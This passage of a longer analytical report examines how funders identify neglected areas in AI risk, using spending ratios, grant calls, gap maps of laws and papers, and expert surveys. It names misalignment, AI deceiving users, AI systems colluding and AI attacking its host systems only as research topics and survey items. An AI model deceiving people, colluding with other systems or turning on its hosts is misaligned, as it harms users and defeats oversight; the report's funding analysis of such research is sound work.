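Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether to enter the field. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, later asked what a donor should fund in it. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) is the resulting guide, based on a technical report of about 140 pages. When a reader asked what "advanced AI" meant, Barnes answered that he used the term loosely, for roughly what others call transformative AI, and had avoided a strict definition except where one mattered. A loose definition lets a study cover many kinds of harm, but it also makes funding harder to count because it is unclear which work belongs to the field.

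The report's best-known figure is that the world spends $250 on making AI more capable for every $1 on making it safe. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, Barnes explains that philanthropists spent about $100 million on AI safety in 2023, while companies and investors spent about $25 billion on building generative AI systems. The comparison therefore leaves out safety work that companies and governments pay for. The British government alone committed £100 million in 2023 to what became its AI safety institute. Counting that money as if it were all spent in one year would bring the ratio closer to 110 to 1. Barnes also guessed that 10–20% of the staff at some leading companies, including DeepMind, worked on safety, but he thought many other companies had no team for such risks.

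Even a perfect version of this ratio would be little help in estimating what another grant could achieve, because the ITN formula doesn't include spending on capabilities. That spending matters only indirectly, for instance by bringing the danger closer or raising safety researchers' salaries.

To find gaps within technical research, Barnes asked what AI companies were likely to pay for without help. Training models on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes products more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to fund it. The same is partly true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He expected companies to neglect work that was more theoretical, such as research on whether highly capable systems would tend to seek power. Another example was research on "inner misalignment", where a system appears to have learned the intended goal in training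 but pursues a different one in new situations.

His interviewer objected that a company would also lose money if its product passed every test and then misbehaved after release. Barnes agreed that companies had some incentive to prevent this, but returned to his observation that they spent most of their effort elsewhere. Incentives are a good guide to where gaps are likely, but the method can go wrong if a funder doesn't also check what companies actually do, which can change within a year.

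The guide compares AI companies to factories that pollute a river and leave others to suffer the harm. In a comment on the guide, Matthew Barnett replied that an existential catastrophe would kill the developers too, so the main problem is that nobody can foresee the effects of deploying AI widely. Donors should fund work on regulation or liability if companies knowingly impose risks on others, but research into how AI will affect the world is a better use of money if the companies act out of ignorance. Both explanations could be partly true, because a company that would suffer in a disaster still bears only a small part of the total harm and may take more risk than society would choose.

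Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* moves fairly directly from risks to grants. It names four areas for donors and recommends one organisation for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for making society more resilient, the Institute for Law and AI for improving government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordinating the major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research. This lets a donor spread money across different approaches. But the layout doesn't show which of the four would achieve most with an extra dollar, and the best two organisations could well be in the same area.

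By 2026 Founders Pledge's analysts were naming much narrower gaps. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes how they directed about $1.2 million to five projects in those six months. They began with institutions that already had a job to do and asked what was stopping them from doing it. In August 2026, for example, the EU's AI Office was to gain the power to enforce rules on the most advanced models. Those rules cover manipulation of users, but the office lacked the capacity to test for it, and Google was the only major AI company that tracked it in a published safety framework. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of manipulation that the office could use. It also gave $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable between companies.

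The other two grants addressed the risk that governments would dismantle these institutions, or that their supporters would duplicate each other's work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety bodies, and Future Matters received about $300,000 to coordinate roughly 130 organisations. Grants chosen this way have a clear purpose and a deadline, and a funder can later check whether the AI Office used the tests. But the method works only where an institution is already responsible for a risk. Nobody has a legal duty to prevent the gradual loss of human influence, so a funder looking for institutions that are failing at their jobs would miss that risk.

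### What calls for proposals reveal

A funder's staff can study only a limited number of areas, so funders also ask outsiders to show them what is missing. The most common way to do this is a request for proposals, a public call for applications on topics the funder specifies. The Future of Life Institute issued one in 2015 to distribute Musk's donation. Its topics included proving that software meets its specification, the law on autonomous weapons, and the economics of a society with few jobs. Karnofsky's team reported that about 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million.

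Applications exceeded the available funds tenfold, which was useful evidence that a lack of money was holding back at least some research. Counting only the established institutes would have suggested that hardly anyone was available. But the field couldn't necessarily have spent ten times as much well. Researchers often describe work they already wanted to do in a new funder's preferred terms, so funders have to review the proposals to learn how many would have reduced the risk.

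Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call listed 21 research areas, and its call for work on AI governance listed six. Such lists are in effect lists of gaps that the funder has already found. The applications then show which topics have capable teams and which attract nobody. Topics without good applicants are more interesting, but the cause is hard to identify. The problem may be too difficult, the people who could solve it may earn more at AI companies, or the call may have described it badly, so staff have to talk to researchers to find out which. Funders also learn nothing from a call about risks missing from the list, since few people will spend weeks on a proposal that the funder hasn't asked for.

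Public funders use similar lists. The UK's AI Security Institute sets the research topics for its Alignment Project and has framed many of them for specific academic disciplines, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. This can reach people who would never have thought of applying to an AI safety fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public body, gives individuals more discretion. It appoints programme directors, who each choose a promising area that few people are exploring, publish a thesis about it for comment and then invite proposals. Its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of one director's view that mathematical proof could provide guarantees about how AI systems behave, an idea that a committee might have rejected as too speculative. But the agency's choice of topics depends heavily on whom it appoints.

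An open call has no list of topics, so it can bring in ideas that the funder had never considered. But it gives applicants less guidance, and staff must read many proposals that don't fit. It also favours people who already know the funder and what it likes. Someone working on a neglected risk in a government department or a distant academic field may never hear of the call.

### Prizes, regranting and new organisations

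Applicants to all these calls must be ready to do the work they propose. Funders can also offer prizes for ideas alone. In its 2022 Cause Exploration Prizes, Open Philanthropy paid people for essays on problems it might fund work on. A doctor or civil servant who has noticed a neglected problem can enter without leaving their job or recruiting a team. The funder gets a longer list of candidates for shallow investigation, and sometimes a first draft of the investigation.

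A prize can't show whether anyone is able to work on the problem, and an essay may win more because it is well written than because the gap it describes is large. Entrants also know who the judges are. If they use the funder's published views to guess what it will like, the contest will produce new examples of problems the funder already recognises. Judges could counter this by asking people outside their own circle to score the entries, and by looking closely at the essays whose scores differ most.

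In regranting, a funder or platform gives budgets to individuals, who use their own knowledge of a field to find projects and decide which to fund. Manifund uses this method, and the FTX Future Fund tried it in 2022. A regrantor may know of a talented student or a small project long before either would appear in an application round, and can fund a few months of work without a long investigation.

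Regranting can discover more when the regrantors differ from one another. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of noticing an overlooked project. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five read the same material and talk to the same people, it could be as low as 20%. A funder that wants to correct its blind spots should therefore choose some regrantors whose views and contacts differ from its own, even if it trusts their judgement a little less. Small budgets also limit regranting because they rule out projects with high start-up costs.

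Independent donors do some of the same work with their own money. Coefficient Giving says it has sometimes wished other funders had made different bets than it did. Many of its main grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any one source. Each dollar such a grantee raises elsewhere may let it accept about one more dollar from Coefficient. A small donor can therefore expand a project by more than the size of their gift, though some of the extra money might otherwise have gone to another good project.

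When a funder knows what is missing and no applicant, essayist or regrantor has offered to provide it, the funder can create the organisation itself. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes how its staff find a team, help to design the agenda and provide the first money. They did this for a series of meetings on great powers and extreme risks at the US National Academy of Sciences, and other funders later supported the meetings too. Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* reports that six of its members joined its fund in a $550,000 grant to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks.

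Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction on a much larger scale. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for founders, whereas funders using most of the methods described so far wait for someone to propose a plan. The search can show whether a capable person would take on a problem nobody is responsible for if money were available, which an ordinary application round can't. If nobody suitable applies even then, the shortage is probably of people, and a training programme may be a better use of money than another grant.

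Proactive grantmaking also makes a funder more dependent on its own judgement. A stranger's application is some evidence that another person has seen the same gap, whereas a founder recruited to fill it may just want the money. The funder's staff may also find it hard to close an organisation they helped create. Coefficient could guard against both problems by asking someone uninvolved to review the case for each new organisation before it starts, and by agreeing in advance on what result would lead it to stop funding it. This would add to the staff time proactive grantmaking takes, which is already substantial.

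## Can a map of existing work show where the gaps are?

Calls for proposals tell a funder what applicants would like to do. To learn what people are already doing, a funder can commission a landscape scan, a survey of who works on what in a field. If the results are laid out so that empty areas stand out, the survey becomes a gap map. Making one takes four steps:

1. Choose a list of risks, or of interventions such as safety testing and lobbying.
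2. Count the money, people, papers or rules that go to each item.
3. Compare the counts with a measure of need, such as how severe experts think each risk is.
4. Check whether an item with a low count is a real gap.

One researcher with a language model can do most of the first three steps at a desk, but the fourth usually requires talking to people in the field.

### A shared list of risks

Several gap maps use the same list of risks, *The AI Risk Repository*, from a group at MIT (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). *The AI Risk Repository* collects risks from published frameworks, which are documents that classify the dangers of AI. The first release had more than 700 risks, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. By March 2026 it had 1,725, from 74 frameworks. Slattery's team found 43 of the frameworks by screening almost 8,000 records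 in a systematic search, and experts later suggested the other 31.

The team sorted the risks both by cause and by type of harm. For cause, they recorded whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. They grouped the types of harm into seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. These range from discrimination and loss of privacy to power centralisation, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding. About 13% of the entries fitted no subdomain, because they were too vague or didn't describe a risk.

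The list reveals some gaps before anyone counts the work on each risk. The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, so a funder who took its list from a typical framework would leave out two thirds of them. More than three quarters of the frameworks mention some kind of AI safety failure, but only 7% mention multi-agent risks, and just two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure how often people write about a risk. The repository has no data on likelihood or severity, and a risk may appear in many frameworks because their authors borrowed from each other.

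A funder can also start from a list of interventions, which is closer to what it pays for. For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents. A map with risks as rows and interventions as columns can show that a risk has plenty of research papers but nobody drafting laws about it.

### Counting laws and policies

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied the 24 subdomains to 684 US federal documents, including both proposed and enacted laws. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and their latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model had rated each document's coverage of each risk as absent, minimal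 or good. "Good" meant that the document described specific measures, usually for at least a paragraph. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable or incapable systems | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
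| Devaluation of human work and creativity | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Hung's team suggests that lawmakers write most about risks that resemble ones they already regulate, such as privacy and computer security. The gaps tend to be where harms are indirect or build up slowly, or where nobody is clearly responsible.

Power centralisation looks like the clearest mismatch between coverage and need. Only one federal document covers it well, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) places it among the five most severe risks. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers. Its ratings are little help with AI welfare, because the severity scale had no category for harm to AI systems (or to animals).

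Hung's team compared need with coverage more formally for sectors of the economy. They rescaled experts' 1-to-5 ratings of each sector's vulnerability to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector. A sector rated 5 and mentioned in 30% of the documents has a gap of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Ratings and shares of documents have no common unit, so the team used the results only to rank sectors.

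Finance had the largest gap on this measure, and when the team also accounted for how detailed the coverage was, finance and healthcare had the two largest gaps. But both sectors are heavily regulated by general laws, which AGORA mostly leaves out because they aren't specifically about AI. The study doesn't show whether AI in banks and hospitals lacks rules or already falls under older ones. A funder would have to ask a financial regulator which AI failures it has no power to act on.

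The choice of documents also affects which risks look neglected. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). For alignment and control, Anthropic's safety policy scores 2.3 and the EU's AI Act 1.3. For economic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0. Adding company policies to a map of laws makes alignment and control look better covered but makes little difference for economic risks. However, companies can rewrite their policies, and none of the voluntary documents scored 3 on any risk.

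The essay's average score of 0.64 is low, but averages are a poor guide to gaps. If one binding law fully covered a risk and the other 20 documents ignored it, the average would be 0.14, even though companies subject to that law would have to comply. A funder would learn more from the highest score among each country's binding rules.

### Counting papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts papers to measure how much research deals with AI systems that people already use. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research, with help from a language model. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a proportional share of the credit.

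They then searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and factual accuracy. About 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers matched. Only 22 papers dealt with effects on people's behaviour, such as persuasion, and none studied addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Strauss's team argues that companies have little reason to publish research that could hurt sales or be used in a lawsuit, and that outside researchers can't fill the gap without data on how people use the products.

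Keyword counts of research on deployed systems are rough. The medical search used keywords such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could undercount this research by missing, for example, a paper about AI advice to patients. The finance search overcounted it by picking up any abstract with the word "financial", and only 18% of the papers it found were about safety or reliability.

The results also depend on whether one counts papers or citations. Across all generative AI research, the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies (3,578 against 1,527, after sharing credit), but the companies' papers received more citations (about 120,000 against about 79,000). Paper counts better indicate how many people work on a topic, while citations indicate whose work others use.

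Strauss's team and the MIT group seem to disagree about what is neglected, but both could be right. In the MIT repository, 62% of the risks occur after a system's release and only 13% before it, and Slattery and colleagues warn that this emphasis could hide dangers from development itself. Strauss's team complains that companies mostly study models before release. But the repository lists harms, while the team's paper count measures research, and researchers can test a model before release for harms that would occur only afterwards.

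### When company spending reverses the ranking

Foundations know more about each other's grants than about what companies spend on safety, so their maps tend to leave company spending out. This invented example has three areas, with the need for work in each scored by experts:

| Area | Need | Grants per year | Company spending per year | Need per $1M, grants only | Need per $1M, all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
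| Making models follow instructions safely | 60 | $20M | $280M | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Defending against AI-assisted hacking | 48 | $30M | $50M | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Preventing a small group from seizing power | 40 | $40M | $0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the map counts only grants, safe instruction-following looks most neglected and preventing a seizure of power looks least neglected. Adding company spending reverses the order. If returns diminish with total spending in each area, the ranking that includes company spending is the better guide to where another grant would help.

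Counting every company dollar in full may be too much, since some of the work it funds serves the company's own products or never reaches outsiders. If the same fraction of company spending in each area replaces work that a grant would pay for, instruction-following stays first only when that fraction is below about 8%. Defence against hacking ranks first between 8% and 36%, and preventing a seizure of power ranks first above 36%. A funder who can't obtain company budgets can still do this calculation with a range of guesses, then ask people at the companies whether the true fraction is likely to be above or below the point where the ranking changes.

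The paper counts by Strauss and colleagues contain a small real reversal of this kind. They found fewer university papers on accuracy (28) than on finance (36). Including company papers makes finance the less studied of the two, with 45 papers compared with 52 on accuracy.

### A scan that began with the answer half chosen

In 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, commissioned a landscape report from Michael Dickens, the writer who had argued that people overuse the ITN framework. Dickens had three months to write the report, which covers 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organisations, according to its summary. The summary lists policy advocacy and AI for animal welfare as neglected, along with non-technical work that would be useful if transformative AI arrives soon. Dickens recommends four projects: briefing policymakers on existential risk, drafting legislation, persuading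 AI companies to train models to care about animals, and planning how to protect animals after transformative AI arrives.

Dickens's search was narrower than the figure of 34 areas suggests. Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad search, but to save time he narrowed the field to two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and making advanced AI go well for animals, before listing possible projects and the organisations working on them. He left out technical research because he lacked the expertise and because several funders were already looking for neglected topics there. He chose advocacy over policy research because he believed it received much less money.

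His evidence for that belief was thin. He says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research and how much into policy and advocacy. He cites one estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. The summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, adds that advocacy and similar work receives less than 10% as much funding as research, based on "quick estimates". The conclusion could easily be right, but it was mostly an assumption that guided the scan, so the scan isn't independent evidence for it.

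Dickens also set aside several risks that he considers more neglected than misalignment, including the mistreatment of AI systems, misuse that threatens human survival, and the gradual loss of human influence. He writes that some problems of this kind have only one person in the world working on them. He left them out because he expected transformative AI to arrive soon. He reasoned that early work would add little if that AI could help solve these problems, and that if it couldn't, there was too little time to solve them without it. He concedes that the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it.

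The report is therefore more useful for finding gaps within each of the two areas than for comparing them. Dickens names seven organisations that talk to policymakers about existential risk, some with at most one person doing so full-time. He names only three that draft legislation on it, one of which was mostly defunct. A funder can check these findings. Dickens recommends no AI welfare projects, but that doesn't mean he looked for them and found none worth funding. A funder who expects transformative AI to take 20 years would have less reason to drop the risks Dickens set aside, and more reason to fund research.

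Dickens's case for AI and animals also depends on an assumption about size. In an argument he calls "extremely basic", he supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. Since work on this receives far less than 20% of what AI safety receives, he infers that another dollar would go further there. This treats the animal problem as a fifth as large as the one AI safety addresses, but their relative size also depends on how likely misalignment is and how bad each outcome would be.

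He had only three months, or about 60 working days, but he could have narrowed the field later. Two days on each of a dozen areas would have left 36 days for the two most promising, and readers would have had comparable notes on all twelve.

Dickens also points out that counting company money can make policy advocacy look better funded than it is. He believes AI companies spend heavily on policy, mostly to oppose safety regulation, which makes safety advocates' job harder. Money that works against the funder's aim belongs in a separate column.

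### Checking an empty cell

Some work leaves no public trace. People at AI companies told Dickens that one leading company already tests its models on animal welfare, and he notes that groups which draft bills often don't publish them. Strauss's team found that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and suggests that the company may be holding back papers for competitive reasons. A fall in the number of papers can therefore reflect more secrecy as well as less work. Funders can ask people who would know about unpublished work, such as recent employees, civil servants and the groups a new project would work with. Companies may also be willing to say how many staff work on a topic, even if they won't describe the results.

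Other work is public but mislabeled. An early version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* put "governance failure" among the best-covered risks, but warned readers to ignore this because the language model had applied the term incorrectly. In Hung and colleagues' document counts, the entry named for fraud describes cyberattacks and weapons, and the entry named for cyberattacks describes fraud, so readers can't be sure which count belongs to which risk.

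The language model used to build the governance map had been tested little on rare risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing a model to classify the rest. In the federal collection, about one document in 76 mentions multi-agent risks. At that rate, a set of six would have only about a one in 13 chance of including such a document. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the chosen model tends to find coverage where there is none. This makes its low counts more believable than its high ones, though it could still miss a risk described in unfamiliar words.

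Reading a random sample is a weak check on a low count. If a funder read 50 of the 675 federal documents in which the model found no multi-agent risks, and also found none, up to about 40 of the 675 could still mention them, at 95% confidence. That is more than four times the nine on the map. Searching all 675 for words such as "collusion" or "interacting agents" would probably be faster and find more. For the cells that matter most to a decision, two people should code the same documents separately and discuss their disagreements.

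Counts also go out of date. Strauss's papers stop in March 2025 and Hung's documents in January 2026. The summary's estimates of funding for advocacy and animal welfare date from before Coefficient Giving's AI spending roughly tripled in 2026. A full update may take months, but a funder can date each count and update only those that affect its next grants. The counts should also include grants announced but not yet paid. Proposed laws can be an early sign of rising attention, but a map should show them separately from enacted ones, because many US measures never pass, and some that did took more than a year.

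A risk that isn't on the list can't appear as a gap. None of the repository's 24 subdomains is about harm to animals, so a map based on it would have missed one of Dickens's main findings. The MIT group also excluded documents that weren't in English and documents about a single type of risk, so the list could miss a danger that only specialists discuss, even if they have written about it at length. Similarly, failures of autonomous AI agents and international coordination in an AI crisis didn't fit any of the forum essay's 29 categories.

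A category can also be so broad that it hides a gap. The subdomain for power centralisation, for example, includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. All 21 federal documents in it could be about unfair distribution, with none on how a small group might use AI to take over a government. Splitting the category would show whether they are. To find risks that are missing from the map altogether, a funder can keep an "other" row for work that fits nowhere else, and ask people from different fields to list the risks they expect before showing them the map.

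## What do experts say when asked to rank risks and research areas?

For most risks from advanced AI, there are no past catastrophes to count, so expert opinion is the only measure of need that funders can compare with a map of existing work. Researchers collect these opinions mainly through one-off surveys, Delphi studies and workshops.

In a one-off survey, each person answers once and alone, so a famous professor can't sway the others. The organisers can also reach hundreds of people cheaply. But people who misread a question never find out, and nobody learns from anyone else. If half the respondents think "loss of control" means a rogue AI system and half think it means people relying on AI too much, the average answer won't show how worried they are about either danger.

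A Delphi study adds rounds in which participants can change their anonymous ratings after reading the group's answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues chose this method because anonymity reduces conformity and deference to high-status colleagues, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. But several rounds take months, some people drop out, and seeing the group's answers may pull someone with an unusual view towards the average even when that person is right.

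In a workshop, people can question each other, split up a vague topic and pool their knowledge, which makes workshops useful for unfamiliar problems. But the group is usually small, and confident or senior people can dominate it. Organisers can limit this dominance by interviewing people separately beforehand and having them score the options privately. None of the three methods corrects for a poor choice of participants, and even a long list of options can omit the most important one.

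### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy. They ran three online rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

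For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1M | Election interference |
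| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1M to $100M | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100M to $10B | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100B or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The scale has no level that covers a loss of $50 billion. The team originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

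Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
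|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI skills such as deception and weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

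Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 remained at 5% or more.

These percentages can't be combined into a total. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation assumes the risks are independent. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

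The order of the top five also means little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth and all the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals show roughly how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but they don't measure whether such experts are right. Saeri and colleagues point out that domain experts often consider extreme outcomes more likely than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

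About a fifth of the panel also dropped out, since 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Suppose the results covered only those who stayed, who gave a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe on average, while those who left would have given it 5%. The full panel's average would then be about 17%. Even a difference this large wouldn't change the broad findings, but a much smaller one could change the order of the top five risks.

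### What the severity score leaves out

The average severity score gives each step on the scale equal weight, although a step can mean a hundredfold or greater increase in harm. For example, a risk that is certain to be severe scores 4.0. A risk with a 65% chance of being substantial and a 35% chance of being catastrophic scores lower, at 3.7, even though it is the only one of the two that could kill more than a million people.

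The study contains a milder case of this. Misalignment isn't among the top five risks, but mitigations reduced its chance of causing a catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. That is higher than the figure for false information and about the same as the figure for competitive dynamics. A funder concerned with the worst outcomes should therefore rank risks by their chance of catastrophe, not their average severity.

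Even that ranking is a poor guide to existential risk. The top level includes a financial loss of $100 billion, the deaths of a million people and the extinction of humanity. A funder who thinks extinction is far worse than the other two can't tell from these answers which of the 24 risks is most likely to cause it.

The second scenario doesn't clearly show which risks are easiest to reduce. With mitigations, experts' estimated chance of catastrophe falls by nearly 60% for competitive dynamics but by only about 40% for power centralisation. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fall further than others. Experts may think the risk is more tractable, they may know of measures already under way, or the risk may have started higher. Comparing percentage reductions partly accounts for the last reason but not the other two. The scenario also didn't specify any policies,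 so one expert may have imagined a strict international treaty and another some voluntary tests.

The scale had no category for harm to AI systems, so the team told experts rating AI welfare to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Many struggled, and the team left the results out of its main charts and warned readers not to treat the low ratings as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

Experts understood the question very differently, as their written comments show. One thought there was more than a 99.999% chance that the risk amounted to nothing, but said that if AI systems could suffer, people might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another worried more that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems had welfare, and expected the worst of these decisions in the 2030s, after the study's five-year period. Averaging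 the two answers would combine harm to AI systems with harm to people. A funder interested in AI welfare would need to ask about these harms separately, and over a longer period.

### Ratings of research areas

A funder who knows which risks are severe still has to decide what work to pay for. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The survey ran between December 2024 and March 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area.

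Respondents scored their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, it was that an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Here are some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets:

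| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
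| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Most areas had very few raters. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas because they had fewer than three ratings on one of the questions. The top area's perfect importance score comes from three people. If one of them had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have lost almost three points and fallen from first place to sixth. The same change by one of the 16 people who rated hidden capabilities would have lowered that area's score by about half a point.

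The broad patterns are more reliable than the ranking of individual areas because they combine many ratings. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, while theoretical research on how machine learning works tends to rank near the bottom. All the areas about interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30. Several kinds of security work, such as protecting models from theft, scored high on importance but low on tractability.

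An area may score low on tractability only because $10 million is too little to make progress in it. Security work often requires special hardware and large teams, so it could suit a funder with $100 million but not one with $5 million. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend tests and monitoring tools to funders with less than $10 million, and security infrastructure to those with more.

The promise score resembles part of the ITN formula, but it measures how strongly people agree with two sentences instead of how much good the work would do. Someone could "strongly agree" that an area is important whether they think work on it would prevent a few hundred deaths or human extinction. Multiplying agreement scores therefore gives only a rough ordering, and an area that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 10.

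For a funder looking for gaps, the written answers may be more useful than the scores. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list of 105, even though O'Brien and colleagues had consulted about 15 experts when drawing it up. The survey covered only technical work, so it can't help a funder compare model testing with, for example, laws against governments misusing AI.

### Important areas and cost-effective ones

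O'Brien and colleagues combined importance and tractability in one score. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, kept importance and cost-effectiveness apart and published a top ten for each. Their team came from the security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND, and several other institutions. They drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, first interviewing people and then refining the priorities in a workshop. The top six areas on each list were:

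| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | Open hub for security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Standards for the most rigorous red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware that protects AI systems while they run | Risk management for AI agents |
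| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI could attack the systems that host it |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and companies | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Of the six most cost-effective areas, only information sharing and risk management for AI agents are also among the ten most important, and the latter ranks tenth. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the cost-effective areas are mostly basic resources the field lacks, whereas the most important ones tend to need government action or difficult research.

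The two lists are useful to different people. A small foundation could pay for the hub of tools by itself, while a national deterrence strategy requires a government. A foundation might still do more good by funding research that persuades a government to adopt such a strategy, but neither list includes estimates of what that research would cost or how likely it is to succeed.

Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from it. Irregular sells red-teaming and security audits, and its staff helped design the interviews and workshop. The agenda recommends standards for red-teaming, protocols for auditing AI companies and more public-private investment in security. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda recommends risk management for agents. The paper discloses this. RAND also gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked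 them whether the method or the recommendations favoured anyone with a financial interest. These steps make the lists more credible, but reviewers can't tell how the scores would have come out if people with no financial interest had designed the exercise. A funder could ask security staff at a bank or a hospital, who would buy these services, to score the same areas.

### Can a poll find good goals?

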